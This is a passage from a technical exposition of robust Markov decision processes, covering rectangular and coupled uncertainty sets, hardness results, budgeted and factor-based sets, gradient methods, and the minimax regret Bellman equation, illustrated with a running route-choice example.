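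For the first action, the planner allows each probability to differ from its estimate by up to 0.1.

| Next state | Cost of reaching it | Estimated probability | Allowed interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| $y$ | 19 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| $z$ | 37 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 |

To find the worst case, the opponent first gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, which uses 0.7 of the total. It then assigns the remaining 0.3, starting with the highest-cost state. State $z$ gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper limit, and $y$ gets the last 0.1. The expected cost is $0.5\times10+0.3\times19+0.2\times37=18.1$, compared with 15.4 under the estimated probabilities.

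Suppose the second action has known probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0, for an expected cost of 16.3. A planner who trusts the estimated probabilities takes the first action, at 15.4. The robust update selects the second, because 16.3 is less than the first action's worst-case cost of 18.1, and 16.3 becomes the new estimate for this state. An $L_1$ set, which limits the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, gives the same answer if the limit is 0.2, in which case the opponent moves a probability of 0.1 from the lowest-cost next state to the highest-cost one.

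The planner performs this calculation for every state and action, then repeats it with the new estimates. With a discount factor of 0.9, 66 rounds reduce the largest error by a factor of 1,000.

### Can the opponent gain by changing the model?

So far, we have assumed that one model applies for the whole run. In many applications the true probabilities could change over time, so the planner might worry about an opponent who chooses a new model from the set at every step. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, it makes no difference whether the opponent does this or keeps one model throughout. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed this theory in papers from 2005, although Satia and Lave had studied such sets in 1973.

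An opponent who can change the model is at least as strong as one who cannot, but it is no stronger against a stationary policy. Against such a policy, the opponent faces the ordinary MDP described above. An ordinary MDP always has a stationary optimal policy, so the opponent can do its best by using the same model throughout.

The planner cannot do better by using memory. Let $T^*$ be the model made up of the worst distribution for each state-action pair in the robust Bellman equation. These distributions depend on $W^*$ but not on how often the planner takes each action. Substituting them into the equation gives the ordinary Bellman equation for the known model $T^*$, so $W^*$ is the lowest cost that any policy can achieve in $T^*$, including policies that use the history. Since $T^*$ belongs to the set, no policy has a worst-case cost below $W^*$ against either opponent. The stationary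 deterministic policy from the robust Bellman equation achieves $W^*$ against both. In the independent version of the running example, $T^*$ is model 8.

### When actions in the same state are linked

With s-rectangular sets, the optimal policy sometimes has to be randomized. In the coupled version, for example, the planner can bring the worst-case cost down to 0.5 only by tossing a coin at $s_1$.

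A shared budget can similarly make randomizing better than always taking one action. Suppose two actions each fail with an estimated probability of 0.2, a failure costs 1, and the opponent may raise the two failure probabilities by a total of 0.2. If the planner always takes one action, the opponent raises that action's failure probability to 0.4, so her worst-case expected cost is 0.4. If she takes each action with probability one half, any increase in a failure probability adds only half as much to her expected cost, which is then at most 0.3.

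Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that a stationary policy, possibly randomised, is optimal for s-rectangular sets. The result requires each set $\mathcal{U}_s$ to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Convexity lets us apply a minimax theorem at each state, so it does not matter whether the planner or the opponent chooses first. We can then find a model $T^*$ in which no policy has a cost below $W^*$, as in the previous argument.

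The fork example from the first section shows why convexity matters. Its uncertainty set is s-rectangular but contains only two models, so a planner with memory does better than any stationary policy. If the opponent can also choose any average of the two models, it can choose the one in which both actions lead to the bad state half the time. The planner then learns nothing from the first outcome, and every policy has the same expected cost as tossing a coin at each visit. An opponent who chooses again between the two original models at each visit also makes memory useless.

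The timing of the opponent's move also matters. The coin toss at $s_1$ works because the opponent knows its probabilities but has to block a route before the coin lands. An opponent who saw the result first could always block the chosen route, raising the cost to 1. Grand-Clément proves that an opponent who chooses after seeing both the state and the action can do exactly as much damage as if the set were (s,a)-rectangular. Assuming such an opponent is too pessimistic for a landslide that happened before the planner arrived.

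Grand-Clément proves that the number of actions a randomised policy needs to mix at a state is at most one more than the number of independent unknowns there. If the transition probabilities at a state depend on a single unknown number, for example, the planner never has to mix more than two actions. The exact mixing probabilities can still be irrational. In one of his examples, with two states and whole-number costs, the optimal policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73. Algorithms therefore compute approximations, which is enough in practice.

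### How fast are current algorithms?

An s-rectangular update is harder than the one we worked through, because the planner must choose probabilities for all the actions at once. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem passed each update to a general-purpose optimisation solver, which is practical only for small problems. Ho and colleagues split the update into much simpler problems, one for each action.

For convex sets, letting the opponent choose first doesn't change the result. The planner then takes the lowest-cost action, so the opponent tries to make the lowest cost as high as possible. The opponent can raise every action's cost to at least $\theta$ if the amounts of budget this takes for each action add up to no more than the total. In the example with two actions, raising both costs to $\theta$ takes $2(\theta-0.2)$ out of a budget of 0.2, so the highest reachable $\theta$ is 0.3, as before.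 For larger problems, an algorithm can search for the highest reachable $\theta$ by trying different values.

Ho and colleagues solve these smaller problems exactly when the budget uses the $L_1$ or Euclidean distance, and approximately for two divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. Their methods are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. Allowing for uncertainty therefore often adds little computing time when the set has this form.

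Some faster methods make the planner more cautious than necessary. Derman and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that takes almost the same time as solving an ordinary MDP. According to Ho and colleagues, however, it allows the opponent to use "probabilities" that are negative or do not add up to 1, so the planner may guard against models that cannot exist.

### What goes wrong without the assumption

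Without rectangularity, finding the worst-case cost of a single fixed policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method, including many in routing and scheduling. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads allows a tour that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start.

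We can turn any such network into a UMDP. Each town is a state with only one action, so the planner has nothing to decide. The run starts in a home town, and every step spent in another town has a cost of 1. The opponent chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads leaving each town must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of the roads entering it. The condition on entering roads links the opponent's choices at different towns, because a road entering one town leaves another.

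To raise the cost, the opponent tries to keep the process away from home. With $n$ towns, the second condition implies that the average time between visits to the home town is at most $n$ steps. Under discounting, the cost can therefore never exceed

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n},$$

and it reaches this limit only if every return takes exactly $n$ steps. This is possible only if the network has a tour through every town. With four towns and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 7.09, so anyone who could tell whether the worst-case cost is 7.09 could also tell whether a tour exists. The opponent's set is convex and consists of simple linear conditions, so the difficulty comes entirely from the links between the states.

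Choosing the best policy is also hard. Grand-Clément reports that finding the best history-dependent policy is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set contains only two models. The planner may want to use the early steps to learn which model is true, so she has to weigh the immediate reward she gives up at a step against what the step reveals. Assuming that the set is rectangular and convex makes the problem easier partly because it removes the benefit of learning, since the opponent can then choose a model in which the information is worthless.

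The best action in a state can depend on where the run might have started. In an example from Grand-Clément, restated here in costs, a run lasts one step, and the costs in two states depend on the same unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1. In the first state, the only sensible action costs $p$. In the second, the safe action costs 1 and the risky action costs $2-2p$. A planner who knows she will start in the second state takes the safe action, since the risky one could cost 2.

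Suppose she starts in either state with probability one half. If she always takes the safe action in the second state, her worst-case expected cost is 1, at $p=1$. If she mixes the two actions equally, her expected cost is 0.75 for every value of $p$. The risky action has a low cost exactly when the first state has a high cost, so taking it half the time offsets the variation in the first state's cost. Dynamic programming cannot find this policy because it solves each state separately.

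### How much of the assumption is necessary?

These examples show that dynamic programming can fail on a coupled set. In his notes, Grand-Clément proves that, in a general sense, no assumption weaker than rectangularity is enough. For the robust Bellman equation to give the right worst-case cost for every cost function, starting distribution and discount factor, the convex hull of the uncertainty set (the models in the set and all their weighted averages) must be s-rectangular. For the simpler equation that uses only deterministic policies, the convex hull must be (s,a)-rectangular.

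The proof uses the fact that the equation finds a worst case at each state separately, so it is correct only if a single model is the worst at every state. If a set is convex but not a product, we can combine probabilities it allows at each state into a model outside the set. Because the set is convex, we can choose costs that make this model more costly than every model in the set. For a one-step problem with these costs, the equation overestimates the worst case. Grand-Clément adjusts the costs so that choosing all actions with equal probability is optimal, which means the planner cannot avoid the overestimate by changing her policy.

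Two further results concern policies that are best from every starting distribution, as in the example with $p$. For a convex uncertainty set in an MDP with at least two states and two actions, such a policy exists for every cost function and discount factor exactly when the set is s-rectangular. This holds even if the planner may use the whole history. A deterministic policy of this kind always exists exactly when the set's convex hull is (s,a)-rectangular.

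Both results refer to the convex hull because some models in a set don't affect the worst case. Suppose two states each have one unknown probability, and the pair can be (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) or (½,½). This set fails the copying test because (0,½) is missing. But the middle point never changes the worst case, since one of the corners is always at least as bad, and the convex hull of the set is a full square, which passes the test.

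These theorems require the method to work for every possible cost function, but a planner usually has only one, so a coupled set may cause no difficulty in a particular problem. Researchers have also found tractable coupled sets, including the r-rectangular and k-rectangular sets in the next section, by restricting the costs or the form of the coupling.

### The price of a rectangular set

A planner with a coupled uncertainty set can replace it with its rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. To build the hull, we collect the transition probabilities that occur at each state, or at each state-action pair, and allow every combination. The hull contains all the original models, so a policy's worst-case cost over the hull is never below its worst-case cost over the original set. A policy chosen this way is therefore safe, but the planner may be guarding against models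 that she knows to be impossible.

In the coupled version of the running example, each route is blocked in some model, so the (s,a)-rectangular hull also allows both to be blocked at once. The hull contains all eight models of the independent version. Under it, the worst-case cost of the coin toss rises from 0.5 to 1. Every other way of choosing the route after going on has the same worst-case cost, so the planner loses both the better guarantee and her reason to toss the coin.

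A sensible rule for breaking such ties still does not favor the coin toss. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing, among the policies with the best worst-case cost, one that no other policy dominates, in the sense used in the previous section. The paper shows that this takes little more computing than robust value iteration. However, always taking route A is better than the coin toss if only B is blocked and worse if only A is blocked, so neither dominates the other. Both policies therefore satisfy the rule, even though the coin toss has half the worst-case cost in the models that are actually possible.

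The s-rectangular hull causes no loss here, since the coupled version is already s-rectangular, but it does when the link runs between states. Suppose any combination of blocked and clear routes is possible, but "direct" never costs 1.2 when both routes are blocked, perhaps because the operator has to lower its price in an emergency. This excludes only model 8. The planner's best policy is to take "direct" with probability 5/12 and otherwise go on and toss a coin, for a worst-case cost of about 0.79. "Direct" helps because it is cheap when going on is most expensive. The s-rectangular hull puts model 8 back, so the planner goes on every time and accepts a worst-case cost of 1.

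Links between states are common when the same causes affect many parts of a problem. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) considers a model with two states and one action, where the transition probabilities are unknown but identical in both states. The s-rectangular hull lets the opponent choose them separately for each state. Suppose, for example, that a step costs 1 if the process changes state and nothing if it stays, and that the probability of moving to the first state is an unknown $\lambda$ from either state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the first state, the total expected cost is highest when $\lambda$ is about 0.47, where it reaches 5.01. In the hull, the opponent can make the process leave both states with certainty, so every step costs 1 and the total is 10.

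Grand-Clément uses this second example, stated in rewards, to show that being able to change the model makes an opponent stronger when the set is not rectangular. The opponent can alternate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the planner again loses 10 even though every model used belongs to the original set. He also proves that, against a stationary policy, an opponent who sees the current state before choosing is always equivalent to one who picks a fixed model from the s-rectangular hull. The hull therefore reasonably describes a world that can change at every step in response to the current state. It exaggerates the danger when the model is unknown but fixed, as with a patient whose response to treatment stays the same or a landslide that has already happened.

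## Which weaker assumptions keep worst-case planning tractable?

The rectangular hull of a coupled set can include models in which the worst case occurs in every state at once, even when the planner knows that this cannot happen. Several researchers have therefore looked for sets that exclude some of these models but still allow dynamic programming, usually with a little information added to the state. Others search the set with gradient methods instead of using dynamic programming.

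### A budget for deviations

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) starts with a best estimate of the transition probabilities and costs at each state. The true values may deviate from the estimates at no more than $D$ states, and at each of those states they must stay within a given set. If $D=0$, the planner trusts the estimates completely. If $D$ equals the number of states, the overall uncertainty set is s-rectangular.

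A small budget makes sense if deviations are rare and unrelated. If each state $s$ deviates with probability $\alpha_s$, independently of the others, and $m$ is the sum of these probabilities, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the number of deviating states is at most

$$m+\frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\,m}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

With 100 states, each deviating with probability 0.05, and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 13.5. The planner can therefore prepare for 13 deviations, whereas an s-rectangular set allows all 100 states to deviate at once. The bound fails if a common cause, such as a drought, can make many states deviate together.

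In the running example, suppose we estimate that "direct" costs 0.5 and both routes are clear, and that $D=1$. Then "direct" can cost more than expected or there can be trouble at $s_1$, but not both, which excludes models 6, 7 and 8. A planner who takes "direct" with probability $d$ has an expected cost of $1.2d$ if $s_0$ deviates and at most $1-0.5d$ if $s_1$ does. These are equal at $d=10/17$, which gives a worst-case cost of about 0.71, compared with 1 in the independent version.

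Finding such a policy is NP-hard in general, even if the set for each state is only a line segment. A deviation at one state changes how often the process visits the others, so the opponent cannot evaluate each deviation separately. If only the costs are uncertain, the policy alone determines how often the process visits each state, and the opponent picks the $D$ states where the number of visits times the cost increase is largest. Mannor and colleagues show that the planner's problem can then be solved in polynomial time.

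To handle uncertain transitions as well, they change the game. The budget now limits the number of steps at which the parameters deviate. The opponent decides at each step, after seeing the planner's action, and the planner learns afterwards whether a deviation occurred. She can therefore keep count, and the number of deviations left, $d$, becomes part of the state. Write $\hat p_s$ and $\hat c_s$ for the estimates at state $s$, and

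$$q_t(s,a,d;p,c)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d).$$

The lowest worst-case cost from step $t$ onwards is then

$$v_t(s,d)=\min_a\max\Big\{q_t(s,a,d;\hat p_s,\hat c_s),\ \max_{(p,c)\in\mathcal{U}_s}q_t(s,a,d-1;p,c)\Big\}.$$

The opponent either follows the estimate and keeps its $d$ remaining deviations, or deviates and has $d-1$ left. At $d=0$ it has to follow the estimate. The planner solves the equation backwards from the last step, and the resulting policy is deterministic but depends on the state, the time and $d$.

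The state space grows by a factor of $D+1$, because the planner needs to know how many deviations have occurred, not when. With a budget of $D=13$, a problem with 1,000 states grows to 14,000 states. If the planner had to record which steps deviated, there could be about $8\times10^{15}$ possible records after 100 steps. The running time also grows in proportion to $D$.

Mannor and colleagues tested the method on a shop that can hold 20 items and orders new stock every day for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day, but some days bring a rush of 20. When the budget was close to the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as the best policy for a planner who knew the probability of a rush. Planners who ignored rushes or prepared for one every day did worse.

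However, the new game gives the opponent more power, because it sees the planner's choice before acting. In the running example with $D=1$, the opponent raises the cost of "direct" to 1.2 if she takes it, and blocks a route if she takes that instead. Her best worst-case cost is again 1, the same as without a budget. The budget helps only on runs long enough for the opponent to use it up. For example, if a run passes through ten states, each costing 0 normally and 1 after a deviation, a budget of two lowers the worst-case cost from 10 to 2.

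The planner also has to notice deviations, which is plausible for a helicopter pilot who sees a storm or an investor during a market crash. Grand-Clément points out that a planner generally sees only the next state, which rarely reveals the distribution that produced it.

### Sets that leave few possibilities open

In 2016, Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalised the budget to what they called $k$-rectangular sets. If the planner learns the true transition probabilities at some states, this may rule out some possibilities at the remaining states. An uncertainty set is $k$-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, she could be left with at most $k$ different sets of possibilities.

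In an s-rectangular set, what she learns at one state is irrelevant to the others, so $k=1$. Under a budget of $D$ deviations, only the number used so far matters, so $k=D+1$. In one version of the running example from the previous section, "direct" never costs 1.2 when both routes are blocked. All four combinations of clear and blocked routes remain possible if "direct" costs 0.5, but only three do if it costs 1.2, so the set is k-rectangular with $k=2$.

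To find a policy, the planner adds a label for the remaining set of possibilities to the state. This multiplies the number of states by at most $k$ and makes the problem (s,a)-rectangular on the larger state space. She can therefore use dynamic programming, and she needs only a deterministic policy based on the current state and label.

As in the budget model, the opponent moves after seeing the planner's action, and the planner sees the transition probabilities the opponent chose. In the example with $k=2$, the opponent leaves "direct" at 0.5 when the planner goes on, so it can still block either route, and her worst-case cost is 1. If the model were fixed in advance, she could guarantee a cost of about 0.79.

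$k$ can also be very large. If the set is a union of ten s-rectangular sets, what the planner learns may rule out any combination of them except all ten, so there can be up to 1,023 labels. The method requires that a run visit each state at most once, because on a second visit the opponent would have to repeat its earlier choice. Grand-Clément says it is unclear how to extend the method to problems with an infinite horizon.

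### Transitions that share a few factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement instead limit what can be uncertain. They assume that every transition distribution is a mixture of the same $r$ distributions over next states, called factors:

$$T(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i.$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known, but the factors $w_i$ are not. We can think of a step as drawing a factor with the weights as probabilities, then drawing the next state from that factor. Joel Goh and coauthors had earlier used the same form to model how patients' health changes.

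This form alone does not restrict the uncertainty set, since any set fits it if there is one factor for each state-action pair. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore also assume that each factor varies within its own set, independently of the others. They call an uncertainty set with this property r-rectangular. Such a set can link states, because a change in one factor affects every state that uses it.

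Goyal and Grand-Clément prove that an r-rectangular problem has a stationary deterministic optimal policy and give an efficient algorithm for finding it. Grand-Clément shows in his 2026 notes that these results rely on the paper's assumption that rewards depend only on the current state and action. If the cost of a step may also depend on the next state, evaluating a single policy is NP-hard even with one factor.

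His proof uses the problem of finding the largest clique in a network, which is the largest group of points that are all directly connected. Suppose that after the first step the next point always comes from the same unknown distribution $p$, and that a step costs 1 if it joins two connected points and 0 otherwise. The opponent maximizes the expected cost by spreading $p$ equally over the largest clique. If that clique has $\omega$ points, two draws in a row give different members with probability $1-1/\omega$. With a discount factor of ½ and no cost for the first step, the total worst-case cost is also $1-1/\omega$. A total of 0.75, for example, would mean that the largest clique has four points. Computing the worst-case cost therefore gives the size of the largest clique, and no fast method for finding that is known.

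Stationary policies can also be suboptimal. In another of his examples, which has two states, the next state is the first one with an unknown probability $p$, whatever the planner does. Action 1 costs 0 if the state stays the same and 1 if it changes. Action 2 costs 1 if the state stays the same and −1 if it changes. The best stationary policy takes action 1 with probability 2/3, for an expected cost of 1/3 per step whatever $p$ is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected total is 3.33. A planner who follows this policy for two steps, and then acts as if the state she saw after the first step is the more likely one, has a worst-case expected total of about 2.66.

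In an ordinary MDP, costs that depend on the next state add no difficulty, because the planner can replace each cost with its expected value. Here that expected value depends on the unknown factors. If costs depend only on the current state and action, the worst choice of each factor is the one that leads to the next states with the highest future costs. This choice doesn't depend on the current state or action, so one choice of factors is worst for all of them. When costs also depend on the next state, the worst choice of a factor may differ between states that share it.

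With costs of the simpler kind, the planner can add only $r$ extra states, one for each factor. An action leads to a factor state with known probabilities, and the factor state leads to the next ordinary state with unknown ones. Each factor has its own uncertainty set, so the enlarged problem is (s,a)-rectangular and robust value iteration solves it. Each original step now takes two steps, so the discount factor becomes $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

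This also means that the coupling does not change the answer. Grand-Clément proves that every stationary policy has the same worst-case cost over an r-rectangular set as over its (s,a)-rectangular hull, as long as costs do not depend on the next state. Suppose one flood decides whether both routes in the running example are clear or blocked. The hull adds models in which only one is blocked, but the worst case for every policy is still that both are. In the landslide version, by contrast, one route is clear exactly when the other is blocked, and that kind of link makes the hull too pessimistic.

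Goyal and Grand-Clément report that, in two numerical examples, their policies had better worst-case results than policies for s-rectangular sets. Given the later theorem, the improvement must come from using a different set of models, not from the links between states. Grand-Clément describes several extensions, including sets in which some states are s-rectangular and others share factors, but these are also equivalent to their hulls. He suggests that using a rectangular set from the start may be easier.

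### Learning a few parameters from data

Links between states also help with learning. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, consider models in which every transition probability is a known function of a few unknown parameters. In one example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position the probability of successful communication is $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the channels' unknown reliabilities and the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known.

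The usual approach estimates a separate interval for each probability. Schnitzer and colleagues treat each interval as a constraint on the parameters and keep only the values that satisfy every constraint. Suppose the data put $\theta_1$ between 0.6 and 0.8, $\theta_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7, and their average between 0.5 and 0.6. At an unvisited position with weights 0.25 and 0.75, the usual interval is 0 to 1, but the constraints narrow it to 0.4 to 0.6.

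If the constraints contradict each other, no parameter values satisfy all of them. When the formulas are right, this happens with probability at most $\delta$, the error rate the planner chose for the intervals. An empty set is therefore evidence that a formula is wrong, and the planner can go back to the separate intervals.

The remaining set is coupled, since the same parameters appear in many states, and it would be hard to plan with directly. The paper offers three rectangular sets that enclose it:

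- The tightest lets the opponent choose parameter values separately for each state-action pair. The planner has to solve a linear program for each pair in every round of value iteration, or check every corner of the parameter region.
- Another finds the lowest and highest value of each formula over the parameter region. This takes two linear programs per formula, after which planning is as easy as with ordinary intervals.
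- The simplest puts a box around the parameter region, using two linear programs per parameter. In the example above, the box would widen the interval for the unvisited position to between 0.375 and 0.65.

When a formula multiplies parameters together, the method replaces each product with a new variable that has linear bounds, which makes the set somewhat larger. All the enclosing sets contain the true model with the chosen probability, so the worst-case result is a valid guarantee.

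Schnitzer and colleagues compared these sets on six kinds of problem, using the same 100,000 simulated runs for each method and a confidence level of 0.999. They calculated the range of results that each set allows for the true model's optimal policy. The table gives the width of that range divided by the true value, for the largest version of each problem. A dash means the calculation took more than two hours.

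| Problem | States | Separate intervals | Box around parameters | Range of each formula | Separate parameters for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Betting game | 93,825 | 3.98 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Engagement | 19,994 | 0.15 | 15.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.06 | – |
| Glider | 4,757 | 464.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
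| Parallel betting | 151,556 | 3.39 | 0.22 | – | – |

Using the range of each formula was usually the best compromise between running time and precision. On the Mars rover problem it took 2,306 seconds, compared with 2,169 for separate intervals, and made the resulting range more than 20 times narrower. It failed on the largest betting problem, which has 185,209 different formulas. Separate intervals were better than the simplest method because they pooled the data from transitions with identical formulas.

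These gains come from using the data better. The planning step still uses a rectangular set, so the planner would lose the benefit of the coin toss in the landslide version of the running example.

### Gradient methods for general sets

One reason to work with coupled sets directly is statistical. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that with a lot of data the smallest confidence regions are ellipsoids, which link all the parameters. A rectangular set that contains such an ellipsoid can be much larger. In ten dimensions, for example, a ball fills about 0.25 percent of the smallest cube around it.

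Li and colleagues consider stationary policies and describe each model by a list $\xi$ of $q$ unknown numbers from a convex set. For a fixed policy, the opponent looks for the $\xi$ with the highest expected cost. The gradient is the direction in which changing $\xi$ raises the cost fastest. Raising a transition probability $T(s,a,s')$ changes the cost in proportion to how often the process takes action $a$ in state $s$, counting later visits less, multiplied by the expected cost of taking $a$ in $s$ and arriving in $s'$. However, the cost can have several local maxima, so an opponent who only follows the gradient may stop at one that is not the highest.

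The first method, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to each step and moves back into the set whenever a step leaves it. The noise lets the method escape local maxima. On average, it comes as close to the true worst case as the planner wants, but the number of steps needed to guarantee this grows exponentially with $q$. Some such limit is to be expected because the problem is NP-hard.

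Their second method is faster but approximate. At each step it finds the model in the set that looks worst according to the current gradient, then moves part of the way towards it. To come within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a point where the gradient offers no further improvement, it needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The remaining error in the worst-case cost is at most

$$\delta_d\,(2\epsilon+\delta_{\mathcal{P}}).$$

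Here $\delta_{\mathcal{P}}$ is the most the opponent could add to its apparent gain in one step by choosing from the s-rectangular hull instead of the set itself. It is zero for an s-rectangular set and grows as the links between states get stronger. The factor $\delta_d$ measures how much the frequency of visits to a state can differ between models. The guarantee assumes that, in every model in the hull, the process can get from any state to any other.

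A third algorithm improves the policy by alternating between finding a nearly worst model for the current policy and changing the policy to lower its cost in that model. On average, its policies come within $\epsilon$ of the best stationary policy after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. Each round requires solving the NP-hard problem of finding a nearly worst model, so the bound on rounds does not make the whole calculation fast.

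On a grid of 25 cells, the method with noise found worse models than the approximate one when the uncertainty set was small, which suggests that the approximate method had stopped at a poor local optimum. On grids of four cells, the difference was as large as 80 percent. The method with noise was also faster, despite its weaker guarantee on running time. It took 371 seconds on the largest set, compared with 1,950 seconds for the approximate method.

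Li and colleagues also planned repairs for a machine with ten possible conditions, using data to build the uncertainty set. On the same problem, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem had found that policies for the s-rectangular hull cost up to 30 percent more on the true model than policies from their approximate method for the coupled set. Policies for the (s,a)-rectangular hull cost up to 60 percent more. With five unknown parameters, the policies from Li and colleagues' algorithm differed in cost from those of the older approximate method by at most 0.5 percent.

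Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study a simpler coupled set, a single ball around the estimated model with one radius $\beta$ for all the transition probabilities. They argue that the known hardness proof does not apply to this set, because the proof needs many separate linear constraints and a ball has only one limit. They call the problem "potentially tractable", which is weaker than a proof that a fast algorithm exists.

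Their main idea is that the opponent can divide the radius among the state-action pairs, and that each way of dividing it gives an (s,a)-rectangular set. In such a set, the worst model has a simple form. Every transition distribution shifts in the same direction $k$, towards states with high future costs, and only the size of the shift, $b_{sa}$, differs between pairs. With 100 states and ten actions, the opponent has to choose 1,100 numbers instead of 100,000. In costs, the worst case for a policy $\pi$ is

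$$J^{\pi}+\gamma\,\max_{b,\,k}\;\frac{\left(\sum_{s}k(s)\,v^{\pi}(s)\right)\left(\sum_{s}d^{\pi}(s)\,b^{\pi}(s)\right)}{1-\gamma\sum_{s}k(s)\,v_b^{\pi}(s)}.$$

$J^\pi$ is the policy's cost in the estimated model, and $v^\pi$ gives its cost from each state. The first sum in the numerator measures how strongly the shift favours high-cost states. The second adds up the shifts $b^\pi$, averaged over the policy's actions, with each state weighted by its discounted number of visits $d^\pi$. In the denominator, $v_b^\pi$ is the expected total shift from each state onwards, so the worst case is higher if the shift leads to states where further large shifts follow.

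The formula uses only quantities from the estimated model, and the resulting algorithm did much better than brute-force search in the paper's experiments. The radius must be small enough that every shifted distribution is still valid. Kumar and colleagues present the method as the first for evaluating policies under coupled transition uncertainty, but Li and colleagues had already published one in 2023.

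### Have these structures been applied to regret?

The methods above all minimise or evaluate worst-case cost, and none compares a policy with the best policy for the same model, as regret does. Regret versions may exist elsewhere, but each method would need changes. In the budget and k-rectangular games, the opponent chooses parameters in response to the planner's actions, so there may be no single model whose optimal policy could be used for the comparison. In the factor model, the factors that are worst for cost need not be worst for regret, because they may raise the lowest achievable cost as much as they raise the policy's cost.

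Gradient methods look easier to adapt to regret. For a fixed policy, the gradient of regret with respect to the model is the gradient of that policy's cost minus the gradient of the optimal policy's cost. The planner can find the optimal policy at each step by solving an ordinary MDP. However, regret has kinks at the models where the optimal policy changes, and Li and colleagues' guarantee for the noisy gradient method assumes a smooth function.

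## Does rectangularity make minimax regret tractable?

Finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, so a fast method that is always exact probably doesn't exist. On a rectangular set, all the unknowns are independent, which lets the planner minimise worst-case cost one state at a time. Rigter and colleagues proposed a similar method for regret and claimed that it is exact on (s,a)-rectangular sets. The running example shows that the claim is wrong, and Rigter has since withdrawn it.

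### Adding up regret step by step

Regret is the difference between two total costs, but we can also calculate it one step at a time. Take a single known model. The gap of an action is the extra expected cost of taking that action once and behaving optimally afterwards:

$$g(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\big[\,C(s,a,s')+V^*(s')\,\big]-V^*(s).$$

An optimal action has a gap of zero and every other action has a positive gap. Rigter and colleagues prove that the regret of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ obeys

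$$\text{reg}(s,\pi)=\sum_a\pi(s,a)\Big[\,g(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\text{reg}(s',\pi)\Big],$$

with a regret of zero in the end states. They call this the regret Bellman equation.

It holds because the optimal values of later states cancel over a run. In a run through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, each step contributes, on average, its cost plus the optimal value of the next state minus that of the current one. The value $V^*(s_1)$ is therefore added at the first step and subtracted at the second, and the same happens to $V^*(s_2)$ and every later value. At the end of the run, only the total cost minus $V^*(s_0)$ remains, which is the definition of regret. The proof requires a policy that is certain to reach an end state.

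In model 4 of the running example, "direct" costs 0.5 and both routes are blocked. The lowest achievable cost is 0.5 from $s_0$ and 1 from $s_1$, so going on has a gap of $1-0.5=0.5$. Route A has a gap of zero, because route B is no better. In model 7, where only route B is clear, going on has a gap of zero and route A has a gap of 1. The equation therefore also shows that the planner's mistake was going on in model 4 and taking route A in model 7.

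### A game in which the opponent changes the model

The regret Bellman equation has the same form as the equation for expected cost, with gaps in place of costs. Rigter and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as costs and apply robust value iteration to them. This corresponds to a game in which the planner picks an action at each step, and an opponent who sees the action picks the model that applies for that step. The value of the game is

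$$R(s)=\min_a\max_{M\in\mathcal{U}}\Big[\,g_M(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T_M(s,a,s')\,R(s')\Big].$$

The planner first solves an ordinary MDP for every model, which gives her all the gaps. She then starts with $R=0$ and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Optimal actions have a gap of zero, so a policy could run forever without adding regret. The method therefore adds a small positive constant to every gap to ensure that the calculation converges.

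The original paper presented this as the first scalable exact algorithm for minimax regret when both costs and transitions are uncertain. The argument for exactness, which works for worst-case cost, is that the opponent seems to gain nothing by changing models during the run if the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular.

The argument is correct for worst-case cost because the opponent's choice for a pair affects only what happens after that pair. But the gap also contains $V^*_M(s)$ and $V^*_M(s')$, which depend on transitions elsewhere in the model, including ones the planner's policy never uses. If the opponent picks different models at two states, the optimal values also come from different models, and there may be no single model with both.

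### The running example

The table shows the gap of each action in the eight models of the independent version. The last column is the sum of the gaps of "go on" and route A, which is the regret of the policy that takes both.

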